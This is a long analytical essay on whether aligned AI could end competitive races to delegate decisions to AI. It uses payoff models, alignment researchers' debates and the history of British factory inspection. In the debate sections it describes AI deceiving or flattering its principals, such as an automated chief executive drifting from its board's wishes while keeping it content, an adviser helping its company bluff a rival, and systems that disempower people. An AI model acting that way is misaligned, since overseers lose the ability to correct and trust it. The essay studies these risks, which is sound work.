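# Whether aligned AI can end competitive races through enforceable agreements

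## The claim and what it would have to show

A race to delegate is a contest in which firms or states hand more and more decisions to AI systems because their rivals do, although all of them would prefer that nobody did. Suppose two freight companies compete for the same customers. In each, the board approves every major decision, including routes, prices and contracts, and would like to go on doing so. Then one board lets an AI system make these decisions without a vote. Its company can now quote a price in minutes, while the other needs a week, and customers start switching to it. The second board can keep voting and lose business, or it can delegate too. Once both have delegated, the first company loses its speed advantage, and both boards have given up decisions they wanted to keep.

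Delegation here means giving an AI system the authority to make a decision, rather than only advise on it. The system's principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf it acts. The distinction between advice and authority is less clear than it sounds. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, describes three ways in which people lose control of decisions: fewer people take part, AI systems gain a say of their own, or AI systems select the options that reach the people who still decide. For example, a freight board that votes on a shortlist of two options, both picked by software, has lost much of its power over the decision even though it still votes.

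Many such races at once, in companies, ministries and the media, could add up to gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence. Moon and Boudreaux stress that no single step need look catastrophic.

The two freight companies could end up in their race even if each had an AI system that was aligned with it. An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal wants it to do. This definition follows *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and describes a system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples because he wrongly believes his employer likes them is aligned in this sense, even though she wanted oranges. The claim starts from the idea that if each system is trying to serve its board, and each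 board dislikes the race, the systems have good reason to help the boards get out of it.

### The claim at its strongest

The argument is that aligned AI makes bargaining easy, promises credible and cheating visible, so rivals who would all prefer to stop racing can agree to stop. They need an enforceable agreement, meaning one whose breach the other parties can detect and penalize enough to outweigh the gain from it.

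The case for cheap bargaining starts with the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people would settle many conflicts privately if making a deal cost them little. In practice they must find each other, negotiate, and enforce what they agreed, and the expense often prevents a deal. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects personal AI agents to cut all of these costs, with automated escrow (a third party holds the money until both sides have met their obligations) replacing many lawsuits. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, similarly describes AI agents that faithfully represent people, negotiating and verifying on their behalf. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect cheaper contracts, enforcement and identity checks, but they add that agents bring new frictions, such as congested markets and obscured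 prices, and they leave the net effect on welfare open.

The freight companies have trouble checking each other's conduct partly because they will not share their decision records, which contain their prices and customers. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes a trusted AI intermediary that could read such records and tell the other side only whether the company had kept to the agreement. Forethought argues that tools of this kind could let competitors choose caution where they now feel forced to hurry.

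Credible promises are hardest to make between states, because no court stands above them. The essay *freeing thucydides*, which credits its central idea to Buck Shlegeris and labels itself speculative, makes the strongest version of the claim. It argues that rival states keep arming because a state that disarms first has no protection if a neighbour breaks its word. They lack an enforcer that can "detect and punish defection". An AI system that controlled weapons and was strongly guaranteed to follow fixed rules could be that enforcer, according to the essay. The verification behind it would not have to be perfect, only good enough to make the deal better than the alternative, which might be war.

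Others doubt that good representation is enough. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks it helps only marginally. Adding numbers to the freight company example helps show what each side has to prove.

### Why both companies delegate

Here, a company "restrains" if its board keeps approving major decisions. In each cell of the table, the first number is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's. Payoffs cover everything the boards care about, including their own control.

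| | Rival restrains | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company delegates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival restrains, the company gets 4 by delegating and 3 by restraining. If the rival delegates, the company gets 1 by delegating and 0 by restraining. Delegating is better by one either way, so a board that looks after its company delegates, and so does the rival's. Each company ends up with 1, when both could have had 3 by restraining. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. An informal agreement to restrain does not help, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged.

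*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists five conditions for a trap of this kind. There must be several independent actors, and each must choose between two courses, one of which harms the others. The harmful course must leave an actor better off whatever the others do. Everyone must do worse when all take it than when nobody does. Finally, agreements must be hard to enforce. The table includes the first four conditions, and the claim about AI is, in effect, that it can remove the fifth.

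The fourth condition can fail. If AI ran freight companies so well that both boards valued joint delegation at 5, they would delegate willingly and there would be no race to end. The claim therefore concerns only decisions that the rivals would rather keep for themselves.

Alignment by itself does not change the payoffs in the table. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) proved a general version of this point. In games that AI agents play for their principals, they separated control (how well each agent serves its own principal) from cooperation (how well the agents do together). A failure of cooperation is measured as the best average payoff the players could have reached minus the average they actually get, divided by the difference between the average if everyone got their own best outcome at once and the average if everyone got their worst.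 For the freight companies this is (3 − 1)/(4 − 0), a loss of one half. Sourbut and colleagues showed that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 1 in a game with two players, two actions and a single equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither player would change alone), even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and never makes a mistake.

If the stake is larger, so that joint restraint is worth 100 to each company and a lone delegator gets 101, with the other numbers unchanged, both companies still delegate. The loss is now 99/101, or 98 percent, yet the temptation to delegate is still only 1. This supports the claim as much as it counts against it, because a small deterrent is enough to cancel a small temptation.

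Sourbut and colleagues also treat agents' ability to cooperate separately from their alignment, and remark that agents with more of this ability would not face a true dilemma. Defenders of the claim are therefore relying on AI that is skilled at making agreements hold, as well as aligned.

### What detection and penalties change

Now let the two companies sign an agreement to keep their boards in charge. An inspector catches a breach with probability p, and a company that the inspector catches pays a penalty F. Delegating then yields 4 − pF on average against a rival that restrains, and 1 − pF against one that delegates. Restraining still yields 3 and 0. Restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does when

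3 > 4 − pF and 0 > 1 − pF,

and both of these reduce to pF > 1.

With p at 0.25, the penalty must exceed 4, which is more than a lone delegator earns in total, so the enforcer would have to take assets the company already owned. A court might hesitate to do that, and there may be nobody who could do it to a powerful state. With p at 0.8, the penalty need only exceed 1.25, less than half of what the company earns by keeping the agreement. Better verification therefore makes an agreement workable with a much weaker enforcer.

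Inspection can also backfire if the inspector is careless. If the inspector wrongly accuses a compliant company with probability q, that company faces an expected penalty of qF, and the condition becomes (p − q)F > 1. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.3, the necessary penalty rises from 1.25 to 2, which leaves compliant companies with an expected penalty of 0.6.

An agreement also has to be worth its cost. Moving from joint delegation to joint restraint is worth 2 to each company, so neither will spend more than that on negotiators, inspectors and arbitrators. If these cost each company 2.5, both are better off racing. The argument from cheap bargaining applies to this cost. If AI lowers it to 0.5, the agreement is worth having, even with the same p and F.

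The threshold of 1 depends on the payoffs in the table, which could differ in two important ways. First, faster AI may increase the gain from cheating. If the lone delegator's payoff rises from 4 to 6, pF must exceed 3, so even with p at 0.8 the penalty must exceed 3.75. Second, being the only company to show restraint may be ruinous. Suppose that payoff is −5 instead of 0, the lone delegator's payoff is still 4, and pF is 2. A company will then comply if it expects its rival to comply, since 3 is better than 2, but cheat if it expects its rival to cheat, since −1 is better than −5. Restraint is the better choice against a cheating rival only if pF exceeds 6. When pF is between 1 and 6, the agreement holds only as long as each company believes the other is complying, so inspections have to provide that assurance as well as catch cheating.

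Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes impose the penalty themselves. If each company responds to a breach by delegating from then on, a company that cheats gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round. With these payoffs, that is enough to deter any company that values each round at more than a third of the one before. Dasdan points out that this result assumes patient players, a game without a known end, and moves that everyone can see. The result also assumes that there is a later round. If a company wins the whole market by delegating first, no rival is left to punish it.

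### Two different races

The race to hand decisions to AI is different from the race to build stronger AI, though the two are easy to confuse. The freight companies buy or rent their AI systems rather than build them. If all AI development stopped tomorrow, they could keep delegating decisions to the systems already on the market.

Most recent agreements concern building AI. For example, the voluntary accord that President Trump and leading technology executives signed in September 2026 covers AI companies' internal controls, outside audits and board committees (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It does not limit which decisions a customer may hand over to AI.

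Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls restraint in use a "way harder problem" than a pause in development, because nations, firms and individuals are all competing and will use whatever works better. Restraint in use would also have to bind many more parties, since few companies can train the strongest models but almost any organization can let one run its purchasing. The race to develop AI and the race to delegate to it affect each other. Stronger AI gives a company more to gain from delegating while others hold back, and auditing methods developed for the first race may also work in the second. But a successful pact among developers would be only weak evidence that their millions of customers could manage one.

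### What an agreement has to accomplish

The condition pF > 1 assumes that everybody knows what counts as delegating, that the companies have already reached an agreement, that someone honest is in charge of p and F, and that there is no third freight company. To end a race to delegate, an agreement has to do eight things, and the claim fails if any one of them is impossible.

1. Define the limit. An inspector must be able to tell delegation from advice. A rule that merely requires a board vote would permit the software-made shortlist.
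2. Strike the bargain. The parties have to find terms that each prefers to racing, and settle on one version before somebody walks away in the hope of a better one.
3. Keep people its authors. According to *freeing thucydides*, people need not be involved in the details of a deal so long as they trust the AI systems that construct it. But boards that sign a text they do not understand have delegated their largest decision in the act of limiting delegation.
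4. Verify compliance. Someone other than the company concerned must gather the evidence, without giving away its secrets. This task determines p.
5. Enforce the terms. Someone must be able and willing to impose F, on the strongest party too. Krier concedes that even perfect coordination among agents leaves a problem here, because those who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it.
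6. Deal with outsiders. A third freight company that never signed can take customers from both of the others, and its gains give them a reason to quit.
7. Keep up with change. A limit drafted for this year's AI may miss what next year's can do, and the prize for cheating may have grown in the meantime.
8. Avoid harming those left out. Companies that can coordinate on how they make decisions can also coordinate on what they charge. Forethought warns of price-setting and even coup plots, and *freeing thucydides* of leaders who use a settlement to expropriate everyone else.

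If each of the eight tasks had a 90 percent chance of success and the chances were independent, all eight would succeed only 43 percent of the time. The chances are linked, though, because AI that can audit a rival's decision records can probably also help write the rule it audits against, and a badly drawn limit undermines both verification and enforcement. Succeeding at six or seven of the tasks might still slow a race, which would be of some value to the freight boards, but the claim is that aligned AI lets them end it.

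## Whether aligned AI advisers would strike the bargain

If each freight board had an AI adviser that served it faithfully, one might expect the advisers to propose a pact before the boards lost control. Researchers have argued about this since March 2021, when the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it.

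The main story starts like the freight race. Technology firms sell software that analyzes a company's cash flow and communications to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the others automate management, in some cases up to the chief executive. The automated companies trade with one another faster than banks and regulators can follow, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Their goods are so cheap that harm is hard to prove in court. By the time people agree that the web is not serving them, they depend on it too much to shut it down. It gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

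Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and once more with banks automating and governments demanding detailed reports. In that last version, some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. People lose control in every version, and Critch concludes that competitive pressure drives this outcome no matter who carries out each step, so fixing or shutting down one company's AI may not prevent it. Because he wrote all the endings himself, the retellings illustrate his idea but cannot show how likely the outcome is.

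### The automated chief executive

Several readers asked how this could happen if the AI systems were aligned with their companies. In the comments under his post, Critch described an automated chief executive that at first meets its board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to hold fewer. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but neither the boards nor their AI systems manage to agree to stop. Critch called this a bargaining failure. He wanted more researchers to work on bargaining, because companies already had good commercial reasons to work on alignment.

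Paul Christiano replied that this chief executive was misaligned. He saw it as a standard example of the failure alignment research tries to prevent, in which a system keeps its board content from one decision to the next while moving steadily away from what the board really wants. He argued that an aligned chief executive would explain to the directors where the company was heading and ask for their help. It could also compete as hard as any rival without constant meetings, and still hand over the profits when shareholders asked.

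Christiano thought that keeping some resources for people would cost a competitor very little. He estimated that if you save 95 percent of your income while everyone else saves 99 percent, your share of the world's wealth falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the share saved, the fall is closer to a third.) But this estimate covers the cost of spending money, and the freight board's problem is time. Christiano's aligned chief executive would solve that problem by setting prices itself, which protects the shareholders' money but denies the board its wish to decide.

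Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepted that AI systems might need special abilities to cooperate, but doubted that people would have to build those abilities in. A company with an aligned system could ask it to design a more cooperative successor. She argued that the systems would even have reason to modify themselves if they saw a small chance that others would do the same.

The freight payoffs show why a small chance could be enough. Each company gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both delegate, while a company that delegates alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Suppose a "conditional" system restrains its company only when it recognizes the rival's system as conditional too. If it never errs, it gets 3 against another conditional system and 1 against a system that always delegates. A system that always delegates gets 1 against either, so the conditional system does better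 however rare conditional systems are. Now suppose it mistakes a delegator for a conditional system with probability e. When it does, it gets 0 and the delegator gets 4, so the conditional system does better only if the chance of meeting another one exceeds e/(2 − 2e). That is about 6 percent when e is 0.1, and 50 percent when e is 0.5. Kosoy's argument therefore works much better for AI systems that can inspect each other reliably than for systems that have to guess.

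Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, thought governments could impose a deal, so the companies would not need to reach one. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion, he noted, and China had one of more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing extinction, and they had avoided nuclear war with one another. If their AI advisers at least did not lie about a coming catastrophe, the leaders would learn that they themselves were going to die. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown while staying ahead of smaller actors.

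Critch asked Shulman for a percentage and put his own at 10 percent or more that, this century, two or more cultures would each loosen their control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He gave about 3 percent at most to a "unipolar" takeover, in which a single power seizes the world. He said both figures were lower than they would have been three years earlier because researchers were discussing such dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate. Shulman gave no number. He thought the United States and China probably would not knowingly take enormous risks with aligned advisers, but allowed that they might, and he expected reasonably good alignment to remove most of the danger. Both men were stating judgments, and Critch had no data behind his figures. His 10 percent also covers only races that end in extinction, so his estimate for races in which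 people at least lose control must be as high or higher.

Shulman compared the leaders' motive to avoiding nuclear war, rather than to timing cuts in carbon emissions for the good of the world. His argument is persuasive for dangers like nuclear war, but the freight boards' loss of control looks more like carbon emissions, because each step is small and much of the harm comes later or falls on other people. Critch made a similar reply. He imagined two cultures with aligned AI. In one, a group starts to put efficiency ahead of human values, so gradually that the leaders never meet to discuss it. Its companies outpace the other culture, which then copies them. Christiano asked why that group should win, since people who care about other things can invest too, and he and Critch never agreed on an answer.

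Another commenter described how aligned AI could start a war in good faith. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be very good at them. The systems commit their countries to retaliate on a hair trigger, tell the leaders so, and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy. Something then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems, and he expected AI that powerful to forecast the risk. The commenter answered that leaders might trust a system's military judgment because it had performed well at other tasks. All the systems in this scenario are loyal, so alignment alone would not prevent the war. The systems would also have to recognize the limits of their strategic skill.

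### The dispute in 2025

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and others, applies Critch's worry to society as a whole. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people only because they depended on people taking part, and that AI will end this dependence. The pressures to replace people also reinforce one another, since companies that have automated can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. The paper concludes that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

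Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted this and pointed to Christiano and Kosoy's 2021 replies. On this view, people with well-aligned AI would ask it where a proposed arrangement was heading and turn down any that left them powerless. He did not think this required much cooperation, since shareholders, directors and officials each have a selfish interest in keeping their own power. One of the paper's authors conceded that aligned AI might find a way out, but thought it would depend on how hard it was to coordinate. If it was very hard, the author thought, people could knowingly accept an arrangement that left them powerless.

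A critic of Greenblatt's view imagined two rival teams of people and AI. The first asks its AI for as much power as possible by the end of the week. The second asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The critic expected that if only the stronger team survived, it would be the first. Greenblatt answered that the second team's AI could compete in the same way and defer to people about how to use what it gained, giving up almost nothing by doing so.

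If alignment is still unsolved, being careful does put a team at a disadvantage. In Greenblatt's example, either team might start up to three months ahead, and the careful one spends a month on safety work that succeeds half the time. The delay lowers its chance of winning from one half to one third, so its chance of winning with aligned AI is one sixth. He thought a team would face this delay once, whereas he took his critic to expect it with every new generation of AI. If the critic is right, even a modest disadvantage would weaken the careful teams over time, and they would need an agreement with the others to survive.

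In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power if truthful AI warned them in time. They are few, they deal with one another repeatedly, and governments can regulate the companies. He guesses that a world in which everybody loses power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He recognizes that this reasoning offers little reassurance to anyone outside that group. The freight boards, and certainly their drivers, could lose their influence while a small elite kept its own.

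Davidson then made the best case he could against his own view. The elite might number hundreds of people, including officials, company owners and senior staff at AI labs, and they might adopt ideologies that excuse what they are doing. AI companies might find that customers prefer flattery to warnings, and stop selling AI that is truthful about awkward topics. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it improbable.

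### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Some of these disagreements are about what "aligned" means. In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit offered two definitions. In the modest one, an aligned system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts among those wants without egregious mistakes. In the ambitious one, it does what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection. Kulveit held that gradual disempowerment can happen with AI aligned in the modest sense, but agreed that alignment in the ambitious sense would rule it out.

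Critch and Christiano differed in a similar way. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought tiny shortfalls could add up, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, but in his scenario the boards gave up the meetings meant to correct them. Christiano thought a system was very misaligned if it knew of something much better for its board and did not care. By his definition of intent alignment, the automated chief executive ought to look for a pact as soon as it knows that the board would welcome one. But he agreed that an aligned system is not automatically successful at bargaining, so the rival may still turn the pact down even if everyone adopts his definition.

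It also matters whom the AI is aligned with. Kulveit expects governments and large companies to align their AI with the institution rather than with any person in it. The officials nominally in charge would then approve whatever the system proposed. He compares them to the British king, who has little say in how the taxes collected in his name are spent. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellions and a beheading, not through a quiet drift. The objection weakens the comparison, but a freight company's AI could still serve the company's growth rather than the directors' wish to stay in charge, and such an adviser would have no reason to propose a pact.

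Davidson also questions whether delegation is a loss. He argues that if aligned AI is more competent and better motivated than people, refusing to hand it decisions could be a grave mistake.

Leaders may not ask for advice or follow it. The researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that an AI that satisfies people's preferences can supply wisdom they lack. Hugo Chávez, for example, imposed price controls in Venezuela even though he could have asked the world's best economists, who would have warned him against them. Greenblatt and Shulman both assume that leaders will listen at least when their own power or survival is at stake. That is more plausible than assuming they will listen about everything, but it leaves out slow losses that never feel like an emergency.

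### Why rivals miss deals that would help both

Even if the boards listen and both want a pact, they may fail to get one because of problems that scholars of war have studied. War harms both sides, so two states could both gain by agreeing in advance to roughly what a war would decide. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders sometimes fight anyway: they hide information from each other, they cannot bind themselves to keep a deal, or they want something they cannot divide.

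The freight companies illustrate the first of these. Joint restraint is worth 6 in total, and suppose now that the companies can divide it by paying each other. A race gives each of them 1, unless the first company secretly has better AI, in which case it would get 2.5. The second company makes one final offer, and it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the first has better AI. It can offer 2.5, which is always enough, and keep 3.5. Or it can offer just over 1 and keep nearly 5 if the first company accepts. The low offer fails one time in four, leaving the second company with 1, but it still averages about 4, so the second company chooses it. One time in four, the companies therefore race, even though both would have been better off sharing the 6 equally.

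An intermediary of the kind Forethought proposes could fix this by inspecting the first company's AI, but an aligned adviser might oppose the inspection. If the second company thinks there is a one in two chance that the first has better AI, it will offer 2.5 to be safe, and a first company with ordinary AI gains an extra 1.5 as long as nobody finds out. Its adviser is loyal to the board, so it has every reason to help the company bluff. The second company can respond by making inspection a condition of any generous offer, but this works only if the inspection is accurate and does not leak secrets. Davidson, arguing against his own position, pointed out how hard this could be between states. One country's AI would have to examine all the code and training data behind the other's to be sure nothing was hidden, and the other country would refuse for fear that the inspecting AI would pass on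 what it saw.

Honest advice helps even less when rivals cannot bind themselves to their promises. Suppose both companies know that the first will have much stronger AI next year. It may promise today not to use that strength to demand a larger share, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is stronger. The second company may then prefer to race now, while the two are still equal. Better forecasts only make both advisers more certain that the first company will break its promise. AI could add a commitment device, meaning an arrangement that removes or penalizes the option to break a promise, such as an automated enforcer. Between states, as Davidson observed, a strong device of this kind would mean giving full military power to AI, and people are still wary of that. States trying to end a race to delegate to AI would therefore have to delegate more to it than they ever had.

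Fearon considered indivisible stakes the weakest of his three explanations because states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another. AI advisers could help a great deal here by searching through more combinations of payments and trades than human negotiators could. But they have to work with their principals' existing wishes. If a government refuses to trade away sovereignty on any terms, or will not deal with an enemy it considers evil, an aligned adviser may point out what the government would lose by refusing, but it is not entitled to overrule the decision.

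### Too many acceptable deals

Rivals can also fail to reach a deal because several deals would suit them both and they cannot agree on which to choose. Stefan Torges makes this argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, and adds that neither alignment nor superhuman bargaining skill would remove the problem. Suppose the first freight company has 70 percent of the market. An equal split of the 6 gives each company 3, while a split by market share gives them 4.2 and 1.8. Both companies prefer either split to racing. But if the larger company's AI refuses anything below 4 and the smaller one's refuses anything below 3, their minimum demands total 7, which is more than the 6 available, so they race.

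An AI system may have good reason to refuse 1.8 even when the alternative is 1, because if it accepts any improvement, its rivals can offer it barely more than that. Torges expects that developers may therefore build in a policy of refusing unfair offers, or that AI systems may learn one in training or by imitating people. The systems' standards of fairness could easily differ. He cites experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Western students offered between 42 and 48 percent on average, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ran from 25 to 57 percent. AI systems that learn from much the same text may differ less than human cultures do, though Torges notes that even identical training methods can produce incompatible rules by chance.

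AI systems may also start from different assumptions about each other, so one may take the other's sincere threat for a bluff. They could try to agree first on a method for settling such differences. But every method favors somebody, and the larger freight company will prefer one that counts market share. Torges allows that advanced systems might reason their way to a principle they all accept, but he sees no guarantee that they will. He thinks today's developers have a better chance of agreeing because they do not yet know which rule would favor them. If he is right, the boards should agree on how to divide the gains before they ask their advisers which division would favor them most.

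### Whether smarter rivals agree more easily

Duvenaud's view depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He raised this question in a comment under Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and said he was not certain of the answer.

He illustrated his doubt with neighboring communities in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat as capable as any human. The diplomats might end the race. They might also compete to be the first to make binding threats, which is also a problem for automated enforcement. Or the less sophisticated diplomats might reject a complicated power-sharing deal, fearing that they would eventually lose out because of a clause they hadn't understood. That fear would be reasonable, and it would be stronger if the other party were cleverer.

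His other example is a population of monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests. Other humans care only about growth and security, and they get richer faster because they do not have to look after any monkeys. They bid up the price of the forest and tax it until even the monkeys who own shares have to sell, and then go broke paying rent. The representatives see this happening but cannot stop it. Davidson replied to a similar comparison that no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys, whereas people would still own much of an AI economy and be its customers. The representatives lose to humans who do not work for any monkeys, so the example applies less to rivals who all have faithful advisers.

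Duvenaud's question probably has different answers for different parts of a negotiation. Finding a trade that suits both sides, or drafting a clause without loopholes, gets easier as all the advisers improve. Catching a cheat or seeing through a bluff depends on how capable one side is compared with the other, so if the freight companies' inspectors and their cheats improve at the same rate, the chance of detection may not rise.

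## How factory laws, labor standards and trade rules curbed earlier races

In 1831 the Leeds doctor Charles Turner Thackrah described how the working day in British textile mills had grown longer a few minutes at a time. Workers used to have an hour for dinner, until one large manufacturer, busy with orders, asked his people to come back five minutes early. Other mills promptly copied him. Five minutes became ten, and then mills had people eat breakfast and their afternoon meal while they worked. The extra output made goods cheaper, so competing mills had to follow, and no owner could go back to the old hours without losing money. Thackrah thought the owners he knew were humane men and that only a law could help them. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) uses his account to explain why Parliament stepped in.

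The mills were in the same position as the two freight companies, except that their race was over working hours instead of decisions. Britain eventually stopped it, but that took half a century, most of it spent making the limits on hours enforceable.

### Laws without inspectors

An 1802 act limited the hours of apprentices in textile mills and left enforcement to local magistrates and the visitors they appointed. An 1819 act banned children under nine from cotton mills and limited those under sixteen to twelve hours a day. By 1825 it had led to two prosecutions. According to a pamphlet from that year, the customary day in Manchester was fourteen hours.

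Many magistrates owned mills or were related to people who did. In 1825 Parliament barred mill owners, their fathers and their sons from hearing these cases, and in 1831 it added their brothers. But outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the people working there could report a breach. An informer received half of the fine, or £5 to £10, a large sum for a mill worker, but he could expect to lose his job and find no other work in the district. Many adult workers employed the children themselves, which gave them another reason to keep quiet. In seventy Lancashire mills, about half of the workers under eighteen worked for another worker rather than for the owner.

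In the freight example, a detection chance of 1 percent would require a penalty above 100, or 25 times what a lone cheat earns. Some reformers nevertheless concentrated on the penalty. In 1833 Lord Ashley, who led the campaign in Parliament, proposed doubling the fine for a second offense and tripling it for a third, with a prison term as well. His ally Richard Oastler had recommended flogging and the pillory. Hutchins and Harrison point out that none of these penalties would have persuaded workers to inform on their employers.

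To detect violations, the Factory Act of 1833 created four salaried government inspectors. They could enter any working mill, question anyone in it and, until 1844, judge cases themselves. Fines ran from £1 to £20, but an inspector or magistrate could waive them.

### Four inspectors for 4,000 mills

According to the UK Parliament's online history of the act, four inspectors were far too few for 4,000 mills and evasion was widespread. An inspector who visited three mills a day, six days a week, would have needed more than a year to see each of his thousand mills once. The inspectors' deputies had no right to inspect factories until 1844.

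Some of the enforcers were also unreliable. Cawood (2020) recounts in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* that the first inspectors owed their posts to political friends, and dined and stayed with the mill owners they inspected. One deputy appeared to be pocketing fines, and another turned out to have taken money. The inspectors gradually set stricter standards for hiring their own staff, and Cawood credits them with helping to create an honest civil service.

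Even a child's age was hard to establish. England did not require parents to register births until 1837, so the law relied on a doctor's certificate that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a nine-year-old. Dentists and cow-doctors signed some of these certificates. A boy in Glasgow got certificates from one doctor after another and sold them for a shilling or two each. Inspectors responded by authorizing particular surgeons, who kept duplicates and later compared them with the children at work.

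Leonard Horner, the best-known of the factory inspectors, told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that competitors helped to police late-night running but not children's hours. Rivals could see a mill's lit windows at night, but they could not see whether a child inside had worked eight hours or twelve.

When an inspector caught someone, the penalty was often trivial. In Rochdale people called the usual fine the "sovereign remedy", after the one-pound coin, because paying it was often cheaper than obeying the law. Martin's *Leonard Horner* describes how Horner and his colleagues prosecuted as little as possible, partly because magistrates who were manufacturers acquitted owners on technicalities or imposed tiny fines. Penalties stayed small for decades. In a list of prosecutions from 1862 and 1863 published by The National Archives, an employer in Burnley paid £3 and £1 in costs for using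 two young workers without certificates, and the inspector dropped a second summons because trade was bad.

By 1894 inspectors were bringing 3,220 cases a year, of which magistrates dismissed only 75, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. Earlier, there had been two prosecutions in six years. These figures do not measure how many employers obeyed, though, because inspectors may have taken only their surest cases to court.

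### How mills evaded the ten-hour limit

In 1847 Parliament passed a law limiting women and workers under eighteen to ten hours a day, starting in May 1848. Most of the mill workers who had campaigned for the law could not vote, but they were organized well enough to support every candidate who promised to back it. They expected the limit to shorten men's hours too, since a mill could hardly run without its women and children.

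But the law allowed employers to place the ten hours anywhere between 5:30 in the morning and 8:30 at night. Some owners therefore kept their machines running by sending women and young people out at different times and calling them back later. In 1849 Horner counted 114 mills in his district that used these "relays", generally from 6 in the morning to 7:30 at night. At one mill in Stalybridge, 335 people worked this way. They had to leave the building for half an hour or more in any weather, and some lived two miles away.

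Relays made the ten-hour limit almost impossible to check. If a worker was missing from her loom, the inspector could not tell whether she was resting, eating or about to start an eleventh hour. The manager of a large Manchester mill told Horner that relays would let owners defy twenty inspectors. The inspectors believed relays were illegal, but some magistrates refused to convict, and in August 1848 the Home Secretary advised inspectors not to prosecute unless they had reason to think someone had worked too long. Horner took a test case, Ryder v. Mills, to the Court of Exchequer. In 1850 the court allowed relays because it found the law's wording too loose to ban them, though the judge strongly suspected that Parliament had meant to.

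Parliament then fixed a common working day. From 1850, women and young people could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. or between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals, and they had to stop at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. An inspector who found a woman at her loom at eight in the evening could now prove a violation without knowing when she had started. In exchange, the permitted week grew by two hours. Lord Ashley accepted this, and Oastler and others considered him a traitor for it. The new rule did not cover children, and 257 mills were soon using 3,742 of them to assist the men after the women had gone home. Parliament extended the common day to children in 1853.

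Cheating continued on a smaller scale, adding minutes to the working day where relays had added hours. Some owners started the engine a few minutes early and stopped it a few minutes late, and did the same around meals. Over a year, this could amount to an extra month's work. They posted a lookout so that they could stop the engine and clear the building before an inspector arrived.

The laws' effect on who worked in the mills is harder to determine. Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts* cites figures by the economist Clark Nardinelli showing that the number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after 1833. But Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, found that children's share of the cotton workforce had already fallen significantly before there was an effective law. Early mills relied on children because adults without factory experience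 were not very productive, and that reliance declined as more adults gained experience. The law pushed the industry in a direction it was already going. A limit on delegation to AI would have to work against the trend, because better AI makes delegation more profitable.

### Employers who wanted the limits

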